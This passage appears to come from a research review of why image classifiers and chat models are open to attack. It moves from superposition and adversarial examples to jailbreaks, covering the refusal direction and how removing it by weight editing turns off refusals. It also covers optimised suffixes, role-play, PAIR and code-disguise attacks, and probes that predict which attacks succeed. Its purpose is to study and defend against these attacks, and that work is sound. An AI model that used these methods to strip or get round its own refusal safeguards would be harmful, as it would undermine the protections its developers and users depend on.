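Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries were active for ordinary and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent, as one would expect if the attack combined many small interferences. Under a weaker, single-step attack, it rose only to 128. They attribute the difference to the stronger attack's ability to exploit interference that builds up over the layers. However, a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also spread any sufficiently strange activation over many entries, so the count alone is not enough to identify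 the cause.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no method yet exists for changing the overlap in a real network to see whether its robustness changes. They therefore cannot say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition, though their results suggest that it contributes.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated relationship. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated the number of features from how the total activation is divided among the dictionary entries. If pᵢ is the share belonging to entry i, the number of effective features is

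F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares of the activation count as 4 features, while four entries with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the level of superposition. In small networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true level.

Adversarial training sometimes increased this number while making the network more robust. It tended to increase the number when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, and to reduce it when the task was hard or capacity was limited. The pattern held for three kinds of network and three image datasets. Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

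These results count against using the amount of superposition to predict a network's robustness. They are less damaging to Stevinson and colleagues' account, in which the arrangement of the feature directions determines robustness. A network could store more features and still be harder to attack if the additional overlaps fell where they did little harm. Neither kind of sparse-autoencoder measurement captures where the overlaps fall.

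### Linearity, brittle patterns and the shape of the boundary

Several older theories explain adversarial examples without mentioning superposition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear model computes its score as w · x, with one weight for each pixel. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by

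ε × average size of a weight × number of pixels

The change to each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the score moves by about 3.9.

An image classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It used a single direction, which had no others to overlap with, yet its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on attacked ones. The attack changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits.

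Stevinson and colleagues reply that linearity explains why gradient attacks work at all, while superposition determines which directions are sensitive. Their disagreement with Goodfellow and colleagues is limited, because in both accounts an attacker adds up many small contributions. These come from pixels in Goodfellow's account and from overlapping features in Stevinson's.

Some evidence from deep networks also counts against the linear theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the input space of networks into regions where each network is exactly linear. Real images and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the theory's basic assumption, but a function made of many linear pieces can still be nearly linear overall, so the theory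 may still hold approximately.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data. Images contain patterns that help predict the label but that people do not notice. Some of these patterns are brittle, meaning that a small perturbation can reverse what they indicate. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using them. In this theory, a feature is any function of the image, whether or not a particular network represents it as a direction in its activations.

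Their main experiment used images with deliberately wrong labels. They perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to another class, then gave it that class's label. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is 10% accurate, the new network was 63.3% accurate when they chose the false classes at random. It was 43.7% accurate when they gave every class a fixed false label, which made the visible content consistently misleading. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about real classes.

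Gorton and Lewis interpret this result differently. They argue that the perturbations work through interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right, so a second network can learn something useful from the perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues add that brittleness need not be a property of a pattern in the data. The same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether it is stored at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision or interferes with them. Both sides can explain the experiment with wrong labels, so it does not settle the disagreement.

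Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two theories. He proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop brittle features, leaving fewer to overlap. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting tested. But the attacks could be as large as a tenth of the average input's length, which was several times the largest value a weak feature could take. Attacks could therefore completely overwhelm the weak features, so it is not surprising that the networks dropped them. It is not yet known whether real networks drop features for the same reason.

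In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many adversarial examples are not explained by brittle patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues never claimed were the only cause. They attacked one network and checked whether the perturbation also moved the average prediction of four others, trained in the same way from different random starts. If the average hardly moved, they attributed the attack to a quirk of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks were of this kind when each pixel could change by 3 of its 255 brightness steps, but only 0.2% were when it could change by 8.

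Superposition could produce both attacks that transfer to other networks and attacks that don't. In the small networks studied by Stevinson and colleagues, attacks almost always transferred when the data determined how features overlapped, and almost never did when the overlaps were arbitrary. We therefore can't tell whether superposition caused an attack by checking whether it transfers.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) instead explains adversarial examples by the shape of the boundary between the inputs a network assigns to different classes. Natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values. In the paper's model, training first moves the boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side.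 Every image is then very near the boundary, and a short step off the surface crosses it. Such a step looks like noise because it leads away from natural images of any kind.

Shamir and colleagues explain the experiment with wrong labels in the same way. The perturbed images form a slightly displaced surface, and fitting a boundary to the false labels puts that boundary almost where the first network's was. They say this does not necessarily contradict the explanation based on brittle patterns.

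Stevinson and colleagues regard the boundary account as complementary to theirs. A boundary close to every image explains why small perturbations are enough, and overlap would explain which of the many directions off the surface work best. No experiment has yet tested the two accounts on a case where they predict different results. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists at least six families of explanations and proposes a new one, based on the directions that a layer's weights amplify least.

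### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They mean that overlap can produce adversarial examples on its own, as in the example with four classes, but a network without overlap may still be vulnerable for another reason, as the linear classifier of 3s and 7s was. An attacker needs only one weakness, so removing the overlap would not protect a network that had another weakness exploitable with a perturbation nearly as small.

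In their own vision transformers, for example, widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions on CIFAR-10 from 0.61 to 0.12, but robustness hardly changed. When each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps, the narrowest networks classified 11.5% of attacked images correctly and the widest classified 13.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 57.6% to 89.1% over the same range, so the widest networks kept a smaller share of their correct answers under attack, about 15% compared with 20% for the narrowest.

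Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out lower capability as the only reason narrow networks are vulnerable. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed low at every width. But the figures also suggest that overlap between classes is not the main source of vulnerability in these transformers, since removing most of it did not make them much harder to fool. Measuring little overlap in the last layer would therefore not justify calling the network safe.

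The bottleneck experiments measured only the final class directions, so the remaining vulnerability could still come from superposition in earlier layers, where the network represents unlabeled features such as textures and shapes. In a preliminary test of the earlier layers of a larger vision transformer, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations of attacked images with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, one layer at a time. The network still misclassified 89% to 99% of the images, so the autoencoder's dictionary entries preserve most of the attack's effect. Later work would need to test whether those entries interfere in the way the theory requires. The same question is open for language models, where the features relevant to a jailbreak also lack ready-made labels.

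## The refusal direction as a predictor of jailbreak success

Language models have no ready-made class directions for harmful and harmless requests, but researchers can estimate one direction that matters for jailbreaks by comparing two sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2024. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each set at one layer and token position. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

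r = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/m) Σ bⱼ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations on n harmful prompts, and b₁ to bₘ are the activations on m harmless ones. If the activations average (5, 1) on the harmful prompts and (1, 1) on the harmless ones, the direction is (4, 0). Its second number is 0 because the two averages have the same second number.

### What removing and adding the direction does

Each combination of layer and closing template token gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose removal best prevented refusals of harmful prompts. They considered only candidates that caused refusals of harmless prompts when added and changed replies to harmless prompts very little when removed.

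Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 open chat models they studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction at every layer and token position, the models answered harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers could also remove the direction by editing a model's weights, which disabled refusal with little damage to the model's other abilities.

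"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" does not claim to establish what the direction represents. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so it reflects everything that distinguishes the two sets on average, which may include topic and phrasing as well as danger.

Later work suggests that refusal often does not depend on this direction alone. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in ordinary conversation and while using software tools, removing a refusal direction to varying degrees. Refusal in conversation often survived every level of removal that left the model usable. In every model where both kinds of refusal eventually failed, refusal during tool use failed at a lower level of removal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports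 that 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions.

### Causing refusal and predicting its failure

A direction can control refusal without predicting which jailbreaks will succeed. For example, removing the refusal direction may stop nearly all refusals even if successful and failed jailbreaks have similar projections onto it.

The refusal direction may predict jailbreaks poorly because researchers compute it by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas a jailbreak predictor has to separate harmful prompts that the model will answer from those it will refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compared the two contrasts on its 70 harmful requests. The direction from answered to refused requests was almost at right angles to the direction from harmless to harmful ones, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.06. Neither predicted the model's decision well, with an AUROC of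 0.648 for the answered-to-refused direction and 0.640 for the harmless-to-harmful one.

Arditi and colleagues studied a single optimised suffix that worked on a small model. They found that it sharply reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction, while random text of the same length did not. This plausibly explains why that suffix worked, but only a test on many suffixes could show whether the size of the reduction predicts success.

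### Ten thousand suffixes for each model

Ball and colleagues ran that test on four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they used a gradient-based search to make 100 suffixes, changing only the search's random seed. This gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which made 990,000 pairs per model.

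Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could even fail on its own request and succeed on others. To explain these differences, Ball and colleagues measured three quantities at the end of the prompt, in the layer where the refusal direction has the most effect on behaviour:

- **Refusal connectivity** is the projection of the request's activation onto the refusal direction, without any suffix.
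- **Suffix push** is how far adding the suffix lowers that projection.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far adding the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

If a is the activation without the suffix, a′ the activation with it, and r the refusal direction scaled to length 1, then

connectivity = a · r

push = a · r − a′ · r

orthogonal shift = ‖(a′ − a) − ((a′ − a) · r) r‖

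Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0), and a suffix moves the activation from (6, 1, 2) to (2, 4, 6). The connectivity is 6 and the push is 6 − 2 = 4. The other two coordinates change by 3 and 4, so the orthogonal shift is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

Plots of the best and worst suffixes already suggested that a suffix's push away from the refusal direction matters for its success. On each model, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the average alignment with that direction, while the three least successful barely changed it.

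Ball and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions, which predict the log-odds that a jailbreak succeeds. They rescaled each measure so that a coefficient gives the change in log-odds when the measure rises by one standard deviation. They first fitted a model to each measure alone, then one to all three together with their pairwise interactions. Brackets in the table mark coefficients that were not statistically significant.

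| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, alone | (0.31) | −1.54 | (0.08) | (0.07) |
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | (−0.18) |
| Push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
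| Variation explained by the measures | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Push is the most consistent predictor because it was significant on every model, both alone and with the other measures. For an average request and suffix on Qwen, the joint regression predicts a 3% chance of success, which rises to 39% when push increases by one standard deviation. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.41%, so even a suffix with a strong push will almost always fail.

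The orthogonal shift's coefficient was positive on all four models when it was the only measure, but including push made it much smaller, and negative on two models. Suffixes that disturb the activation strongly tend to move it in many directions at once, so much of the shift's apparent effect probably came from push.

Similarity of meaning between requests was a poor predictor by comparison. Ball and colleagues tested whether a suffix made for one request works better on similar requests, measuring similarity with both the model's own activations and a separate text-embedding model. The suffix usually did work better, but similarity never explained more than 5% of the variation in success. Adding similarity to the three geometric measures raised the share explained by at most two percentage points.

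The similarity regressions also provide a rough baseline that Ball and colleagues do not point out. Like the other regressions, they adjust for each request and suffix, and these adjustments account for nearly all the variation they explain, since similarity contributed so little. Regressions with the geometric measures and the adjustments explain 84% of the variation on Qwen, compared with about 61% for the similarity regressions. The corresponding figures are 87% and 78% on Vicuna, 83% and 69% on Llama 2, and 66% and 65% on Llama 3.2. Geometry therefore adds a good deal to knowing how each request and suffix generally fares on Qwen, but almost nothing on Llama 3.2.

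Geometry can add information about particular pairings of request and suffix, since push has a separate value for each pairing. Models seem to differ most on these pairings. Chang and colleagues estimated the overall difficulty of each request and the overall strength of each jailbreak template, then subtracted both from their results. This widened the gap between the correlation among copies of one pretrained model and the correlation among models pretrained separately on the same data from 0.210 to 0.525.

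### What can be known before the attack

Researchers can measure push only once they have a suffix, so it can't identify vulnerable requests before then. Measuring it takes one run of the model over the request and suffix, before the model replies, so push could help sort a list of candidate suffixes without generating and judging thousands of answers. To be useful for this, it would have to predict success better than the model's own probability of opening with a refusal, but Ball and colleagues did not compare the two.

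Connectivity is the only one of the three measures that can. Ball and colleagues list it among the properties that strongly correlate with success, but on its own it was significant only for Vicuna. Although the test used 990,000 pairs, each model had only 100 requests and therefore only 100 values of connectivity, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the other three coefficients were slightly positive, not negative as the hypothesis predicts.

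Connectivity did have a clear negative effect on jailbreak success for three models in the joint regression, probably because connectivity minus push is the projection that remains after the suffix is added. Suppose that only this final projection matters. If a suffix takes one request from 6 to 2 and another from 4 to 2, both are equally vulnerable, and their connectivity doesn't help to predict the outcome. But if a suffix lowers both by 3, the first ends at 3 and the second at 1, so the first is harder to jailbreak. Connectivity can therefore help to predict success among pairs with the same push even if it doesn't help when the push is unknown.

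Ball and colleagues also tried to change connectivity by rewording the requests. They had Vicuna write ten versions of each request, then tested on Qwen and Llama 3.2 whether versions with a higher projection were harder to jailbreak. These versions were only slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 and −0.18 between the change in projection and the change in success rate. Both correlations were statistically significant, and Ball and colleagues take them as support for using the measure to guide interventions. But the change in projection accounts for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation in the change in success rate. Rewording a request also changes much besides its projection, so even these small effects may have other causes. Changing the suffix search to reward push gave better results, though success on Llama 3.2 remained rare.

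The measures were even less reliable when the suffixes came from a different model. For suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, connectivity and push had the expected effects, and the three measures explained 35% of the variation. For suffixes made on Qwen and tried on Llama 3.2, no measure was significant, and together they explained 4%. Ball and colleagues attribute this to a lack of successes on Llama 3.2. The null result is therefore weak evidence against geometry as a predictor, but forecasts are hard to build in practice because the models where they would be most useful provide the fewest successes.

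### The same attack under different system prompts

Text before a request can also change the model's activations, and with them the chance that an attack works. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested this by changing only the system prompt. They created each attack once under the default setting, for 50 harmful requests, then sent the same text to the model under five other system prompts. Each of these described a personality, such as an agreeable or an anxious person, and none was written to affect safety.

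The experiments covered seven models and three attacks. In 18 of the 21 combinations, at least one personality raised the success rate above its default level. The largest rise was on Llama 2 7B, with an attack that uses the model's output probabilities to search for a suffix. This attack succeeded on 2% of requests by default and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person, even though the description included being cautious and considering the consequences of one's actions. Personalities sometimes lowered the success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the agreeable personality reduced it from 54% to 2% for a different attack. Without an attack, no requests succeeded under any of these system prompts.

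The jump from 2% to 58% did not occur on two other sets of harmful requests, where the same attack failed against Llama 2 7B every time, whatever the system prompt. Park and colleagues used a keyword check for refusals on those sets and GPT-4 as the judge on the original one. The change of judge does not explain the difference, because in a rerun on the original requests, the keyword check gave 2% for the default and 56% for the conscientious personality.

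Park and colleagues switched to Llama 2 13B to study activations. The attack's success rate on this model varied from 6% to 38%. They recorded the activation at the last input token for all 300 combinations of 50 requests and six system prompts, including the default. They then labelled each combination as a success or a failure and trained a linear probe to find the direction that best separates this attack's successes from its failures. They call this direction a refusal-related axis, but they did not compute it the way Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction.

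The probe predicted outcomes with an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.976, depending on the layer. Park and colleagues used cross-validation, which trains the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. But each request appeared six times, once per system prompt, and they don't describe keeping all six copies on the same side of the split. The probe may have scored well partly by using features that identified easily jailbroken requests. It did about as well at layer 4 as at layer 32, which would be consistent with it relying on a simple feature of the input.

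They also averaged the projections for each system prompt, and these averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rates. They point out that they trained the probe only on individual outcomes, not on the success rates of system prompts. But a strong correlation is almost inevitable once the probe separates successes from failures, because a system prompt with a higher success rate has more successes in its average. For example, if successes have an average projection of 2 and failures −2, a system prompt with a 38% success rate will average 0.38 × 2 − 0.62 × 2 = −0.48, and one with a 6% success rate will average −1.76.

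Park and colleagues ran a better test with 15 new system prompts, which were role descriptions that users had shared online, such as an English tutor and a backend engineer. These changed the attack's success rate on Llama 2 13B as much as the personality prompts had. The rate was 14% by default, 4% for a performance engineer and 64% for a philosophy tutor. The probe trained on the personality prompts predicted outcomes under the new roles with an AUROC of 0.890, and the correlation between average projection and success rate was 0.61. A probe trained on the role descriptions reached an AUROC of 0.943 and a correlation of 0.85.

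The probe thus kept much of its accuracy on system prompts it had not seen. The lower scores suggest that it had also learned quirks of the personality prompts, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. This test used the same model, attack and 50 requests, so it does not show whether the probe can make accurate forecasts for new attacks or requests.

Park and colleagues do not claim that the axis has a causal role. They recorded where activations lay and what the model then did, but they did not move activations along the axis to see whether the outcome changed. The system prompt could affect the projection and the outcome separately. Even so, their results imply that values of measures such as connectivity obtained under the default setting may not hold once a developer adds a system prompt, so these should be measured in the full context in which the model will run.

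### When a score for harm ranks attacks backwards

Park and colleagues trained their probe on outcomes, which requires a record of successful attacks. An easier method is to train a score on harmful and harmless prompts, the same contrast that defines the refusal direction, and assume that the prompts that look most harmful are the most dangerous. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. Its main score measured how strongly the last prompt position attends to a fixed position in the system prompt, and did not use a projection onto a direction.

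Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and wrapped each in one of five kinds of jailbreak. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of harmful replies from 5% to 27%. The score still separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803. But its AUROC for separating the 27 successful jailbreaks from the 73 failures was 0.220, because the successful attacks mostly scored as less harmful than the failed ones.

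Differences between the kinds of jailbreak explain some of this. After Luo and colleagues subtracted each kind's average score, the AUROC rose to 0.333, still below chance. Other internal scores gave similar results, including one based on the model's output scores for refusal words. Across 23 comparisons covering three models and seven published attacks, the AUROC was reliably below 0.5 in 12 and never reliably above it.

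An AUROC of 0.220 becomes 0.780 if the ranking is reversed, so the score contains information about success. The reversal also fits Ball and colleagues' finding that successful attacks tend to weaken the internal signals that distinguish harmful prompts. A developer cannot use this to block prompts with low scores, because harmless prompts have low scores too. Blocking prompts with high scores also works poorly. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only four of the 27 successful ones.

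When Luo and colleagues instead trained a classifier on whether jailbreaks succeeded, using the same internal measurements, its AUROC was 0.930, and 0.875 on kinds of jailbreak left out of training. On a more varied public collection of jailbreaks it fell to 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words in the prompt. The higher figures are based on 27 successes, and a second judge counted only 14 of those as successes. They still suggest that the model's internal state contains information about success that a score trained to detect harm does not capture.

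Jailbreaks can also succeed without a low refusal projection. *HARC* (2026) measured the refusal direction separately from a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful. A role-play attack lowered the refusal projection but left the harmfulness projection intact, and an attack that disguises requests as code lowered both. PAIR, a rewriting attack, succeeded by lowering the harmfulness projection even though it activated the refusal direction. A predictor that used only the refusal projection would wrongly predict that PAIR's prompts fail.

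## Whether different jailbreaks work through one internal mechanism

The rewriting attack PAIR can succeed while the refusal direction is active, whereas role-play succeeds by weakening it. If all jailbreaks made the same change inside a model, a predictor trained on known attacks should also work on new ones. But if each kind works differently, the predictor may miss every new kind until it is trained on examples of it.

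### The case for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, argue that very different jailbreaks have a mechanism in common. (Ball also led the study of ten thousand suffixes per model, but this one compares kinds of jailbreak.) They started with 352 harmful requests and 26 kinds of jailbreak, and kept the kinds that worked well on each model. For each kind j they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change that the jailbreak makes to the activation at the last token of the instruction:

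vⱼ = (1/n) Σ (activation with jailbreak j − activation without it)

In four fairly vulnerable models, the vectors of different jailbreaks all had positive cosine similarities with one another, averaging between 0.49 and 0.66. Two control vectors were much less similar to them. One came from translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, and the other came from an unrelated contrast about happiness.

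Ball and colleagues then took jailbreaks that had already succeeded and subtracted one of the vectors from the activations in a middle layer, at every token. Nearly every vector stopped nearly every kind of jailbreak. Even the vector from optimised suffixes stopped every sampled jailbreak on the three models where they tried it. If each kind of jailbreak worked in its own way, a vector from one kind should have done little against the others.

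To find out what the vectors have in common, they computed a harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful questions with harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. They removed this direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test. The table gives the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still succeeded.

| | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
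| Jailbreak vector subtracted | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Same, without its harmfulness part | 48% | 40% | 30% | 7% |
| Random vector subtracted | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness part from the vectors, the vectors became much less effective on three of the four models, though they still stopped more jailbreaks than a random vector did. On MPT 7B they worked almost as well as before, so the jailbreaks there must share something else. The cosine similarities between the vectors hardly fell after the removal, so much of the resemblance between them may have little to do with why the attacks work. It could instead reflect that most jailbreaks surround the request with extra instructions.

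Stopping different jailbreaks with the same vector doesn't prove that they share a mechanism. On most of the models, the jailbreak vectors point partly away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one adds some of that direction. Ball and colleagues also showed that adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse harmless questions. An intervention that strong might override an attack regardless of how the attack works. On Qwen, where subtracting the vectors stopped almost every attack, it also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

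The same study provides little evidence that perceived harm predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed. On most models, effective jailbreaks lowered the activation's similarity to the harmfulness direction, but the jailbreaks that lowered it most were not the most successful. Requests for poems caused one of the largest drops, yet they succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A persona attack on Qwen caused a smaller drop and succeeded about 96% of the time.

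### The case for separate mechanisms

Kirch and colleagues concluded instead that different jailbreak methods exploit different features, because their probes did much worse on methods left out of training. Average accuracy on the omitted methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe, compared with 70% to 89% on methods included in training.

Some of that fall may come from the probe's threshold. Kirch and colleagues trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded, but the test set for each method left out of training seems to contain all 300 attempts with that method, whatever its success rate. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the most successful method worked only 14% of the time. Suppose a new method succeeds 10% of the time, and a probe scores every success above every failure but also puts 60% of the failures above its threshold. Its accuracy would be 10% + 90% ×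 40% = 46%, worse than random guessing, although its AUROC would be 1.

Low accuracy can result from a badly placed threshold or from missing information, and accuracy alone cannot show which. Luo and colleagues did report AUROC for kinds of jailbreak left out of training, and it was 0.875, but their data included only 27 successes.

Kirch and colleagues also compared linear probes with two kinds of small neural network, which can detect patterns that no single direction captures. The networks were no better at predicting left-out methods. Averaged over the five models, the three types of probe were within about three percentage points of one another.

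Interventions based on a network changed compliance more than those based on the linear probe. The models complied with 21% of 100 plain harmful requests on average. Pushing activations along the linear probe's direction raised this to 27.8%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 15.2%. For the simpler of the two networks, a multilayer perceptron, the researchers adjusted the activations step by step towards a target prediction, which raised compliance to 41.0% in one direction and lowered it to 4.8% in the other. Kirch and colleagues infer that models encode the features behind jailbreaks non-linearly.

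But the perceptron's advantage disappeared when Kirch and colleagues trained and applied probes at a single middle layer, instead of training them on activations averaged over all layers. The linear probes then had the larger effect, moving compliance to 33.4% or 13.2%, compared with 22.0% or 16.2% for the perceptron. The researchers did not require the models to keep their general abilities in this version of the experiment, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

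The two interventions differ in the shape of the probe and also in how they are applied. One adds a fixed vector, while the other keeps adjusting towards a target, so the evidence for non-linear features is weak.

These interventions support a shared mechanism in one respect, because a single probe trained on all the methods together changed how models answered requests that contained no jailbreak.

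### How far the two studies conflict

Ball and colleagues compare a request in a jailbreak with the same request on its own, while Kirch and colleagues compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Both conclusions could hold if many kinds of jailbreak lower the perceived harm but success on a particular request depends on details that vary from one kind to another. That would also explain why a larger drop in perceived harm does not correspond to a higher success rate.

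The choice of attacks probably explains little of the disagreement, since both groups took many of their attacks from the same earlier collection. The choice of models may explain more, because Ball and colleagues' main results come from older models that most of the jailbreaks broke easily. They saw similar effects on three better-defended Llama models, but tested each with only two or three kinds of jailbreak and at most 50 examples.

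Llama 3.2 3B is the only model in both studies. The jailbreak vectors worked least well on it, and 14% of attacks still succeeded. Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred best on a Mistral model with little safety training. Jailbreaks may have more in common on models that are easy to break.

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues used seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models to find which parts of a model jailbreaks affect. In each model they identified two attention heads, which are units that run in parallel with others in an attention step. One, the refusal head, pushes the output towards words such as "Sorry", and the other, the affirmation head, pushes it towards words such as "Sure". The researchers conclude that all the attacks weaken the refusal head and strengthen the affirmation head.

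Their measurements are less uniform than that. They scaled the scores so that plain harmful requests give the refusal head 1 and plain safe requests give the affirmation head 1. On Llama 2 7B:

| Attack | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmful request) | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
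| GPTFuzz (evolutionary search) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The nested fiction changed both heads. Optimised suffixes and PAIR strengthened the affirmation head without changing the refusal head, while GPTFuzz mainly changed the refusal head. These results don't fit a single mechanism shared by all attacks, or a separate one for each. A predictor that used only the refusal head would miss suffixes and PAIR on this model.

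### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The contrast between harmful and harmless prompts can reflect both whether the model recognises harm and whether it is inclined to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by measuring them at different tokens. According to *HARC*, they obtained a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction from the template tokens that follow it, using the same prompts for both.

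*HARC* repeats this with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, where an attack can change one without the other. At layer 27, the role-play attack DAN lowers only refusal, while PAIR lowers only harmfulness. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code, lowers both, so its prompts look much like harmless ones.

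This division is less clear on Qwen 2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR both have moderate to high readings on both directions. *HARC* includes only successful attacks, so it cannot show that failed ones have different readings. PAIR's low harmfulness reading may be partly correct, because rewriting a request can make it milder.

Other researchers have divided refusal itself into several directions. According to Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues describe refusal in terms of cones, each made up of a few basic directions and every mixture of them with positive weights. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly analyse safety in terms of several directions at right angles to each other.

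Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is harder when refusal depends on more than one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever its reading on either of two directions exceeds 3, and a harmful request produces a reading of 4 on both. One attack changes the readings to (1, 4) and fails, while another changes them to (2, 2) and succeeds. Someone who measured only the first direction would expect the failed attack to work better.

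### Where in the prompt to look

In many role-play attacks, the harmful request is still stated explicitly within a persona and a story. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the model still detects it. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and put both into four role-play prompts, such as a military intelligence briefing. Across four models, refusal rates were between 41.0% and 99.4% without role-play and at most 10.4% with it.

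They measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests survives the role-play. If r is the average difference without role-play and δ the average difference with it, the surviving share is

(δ · r) / (r · r)

A share of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction. For example, if r is (4, 0) and δ is (1, 2), the share is 4/16 = 0.25.

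When role-play overcame a refusal, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference between the internal representations of harmful and harmless requests remained at the request itself in the late layers of three models. Only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused. The representations thus still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones while the model processes them, but the distinction weakens before the answer begins, and it weakens more when the attack works.

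These are averages over groups of requests, so they do not show how well the reading would predict individual outcomes. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts also had a system message that the role-play prompts lacked, but Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with no system message in either case.

Even a single role-play prompt can work through more than one part of the model. Chowdhury and colleagues divided their prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. In prompts without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points.

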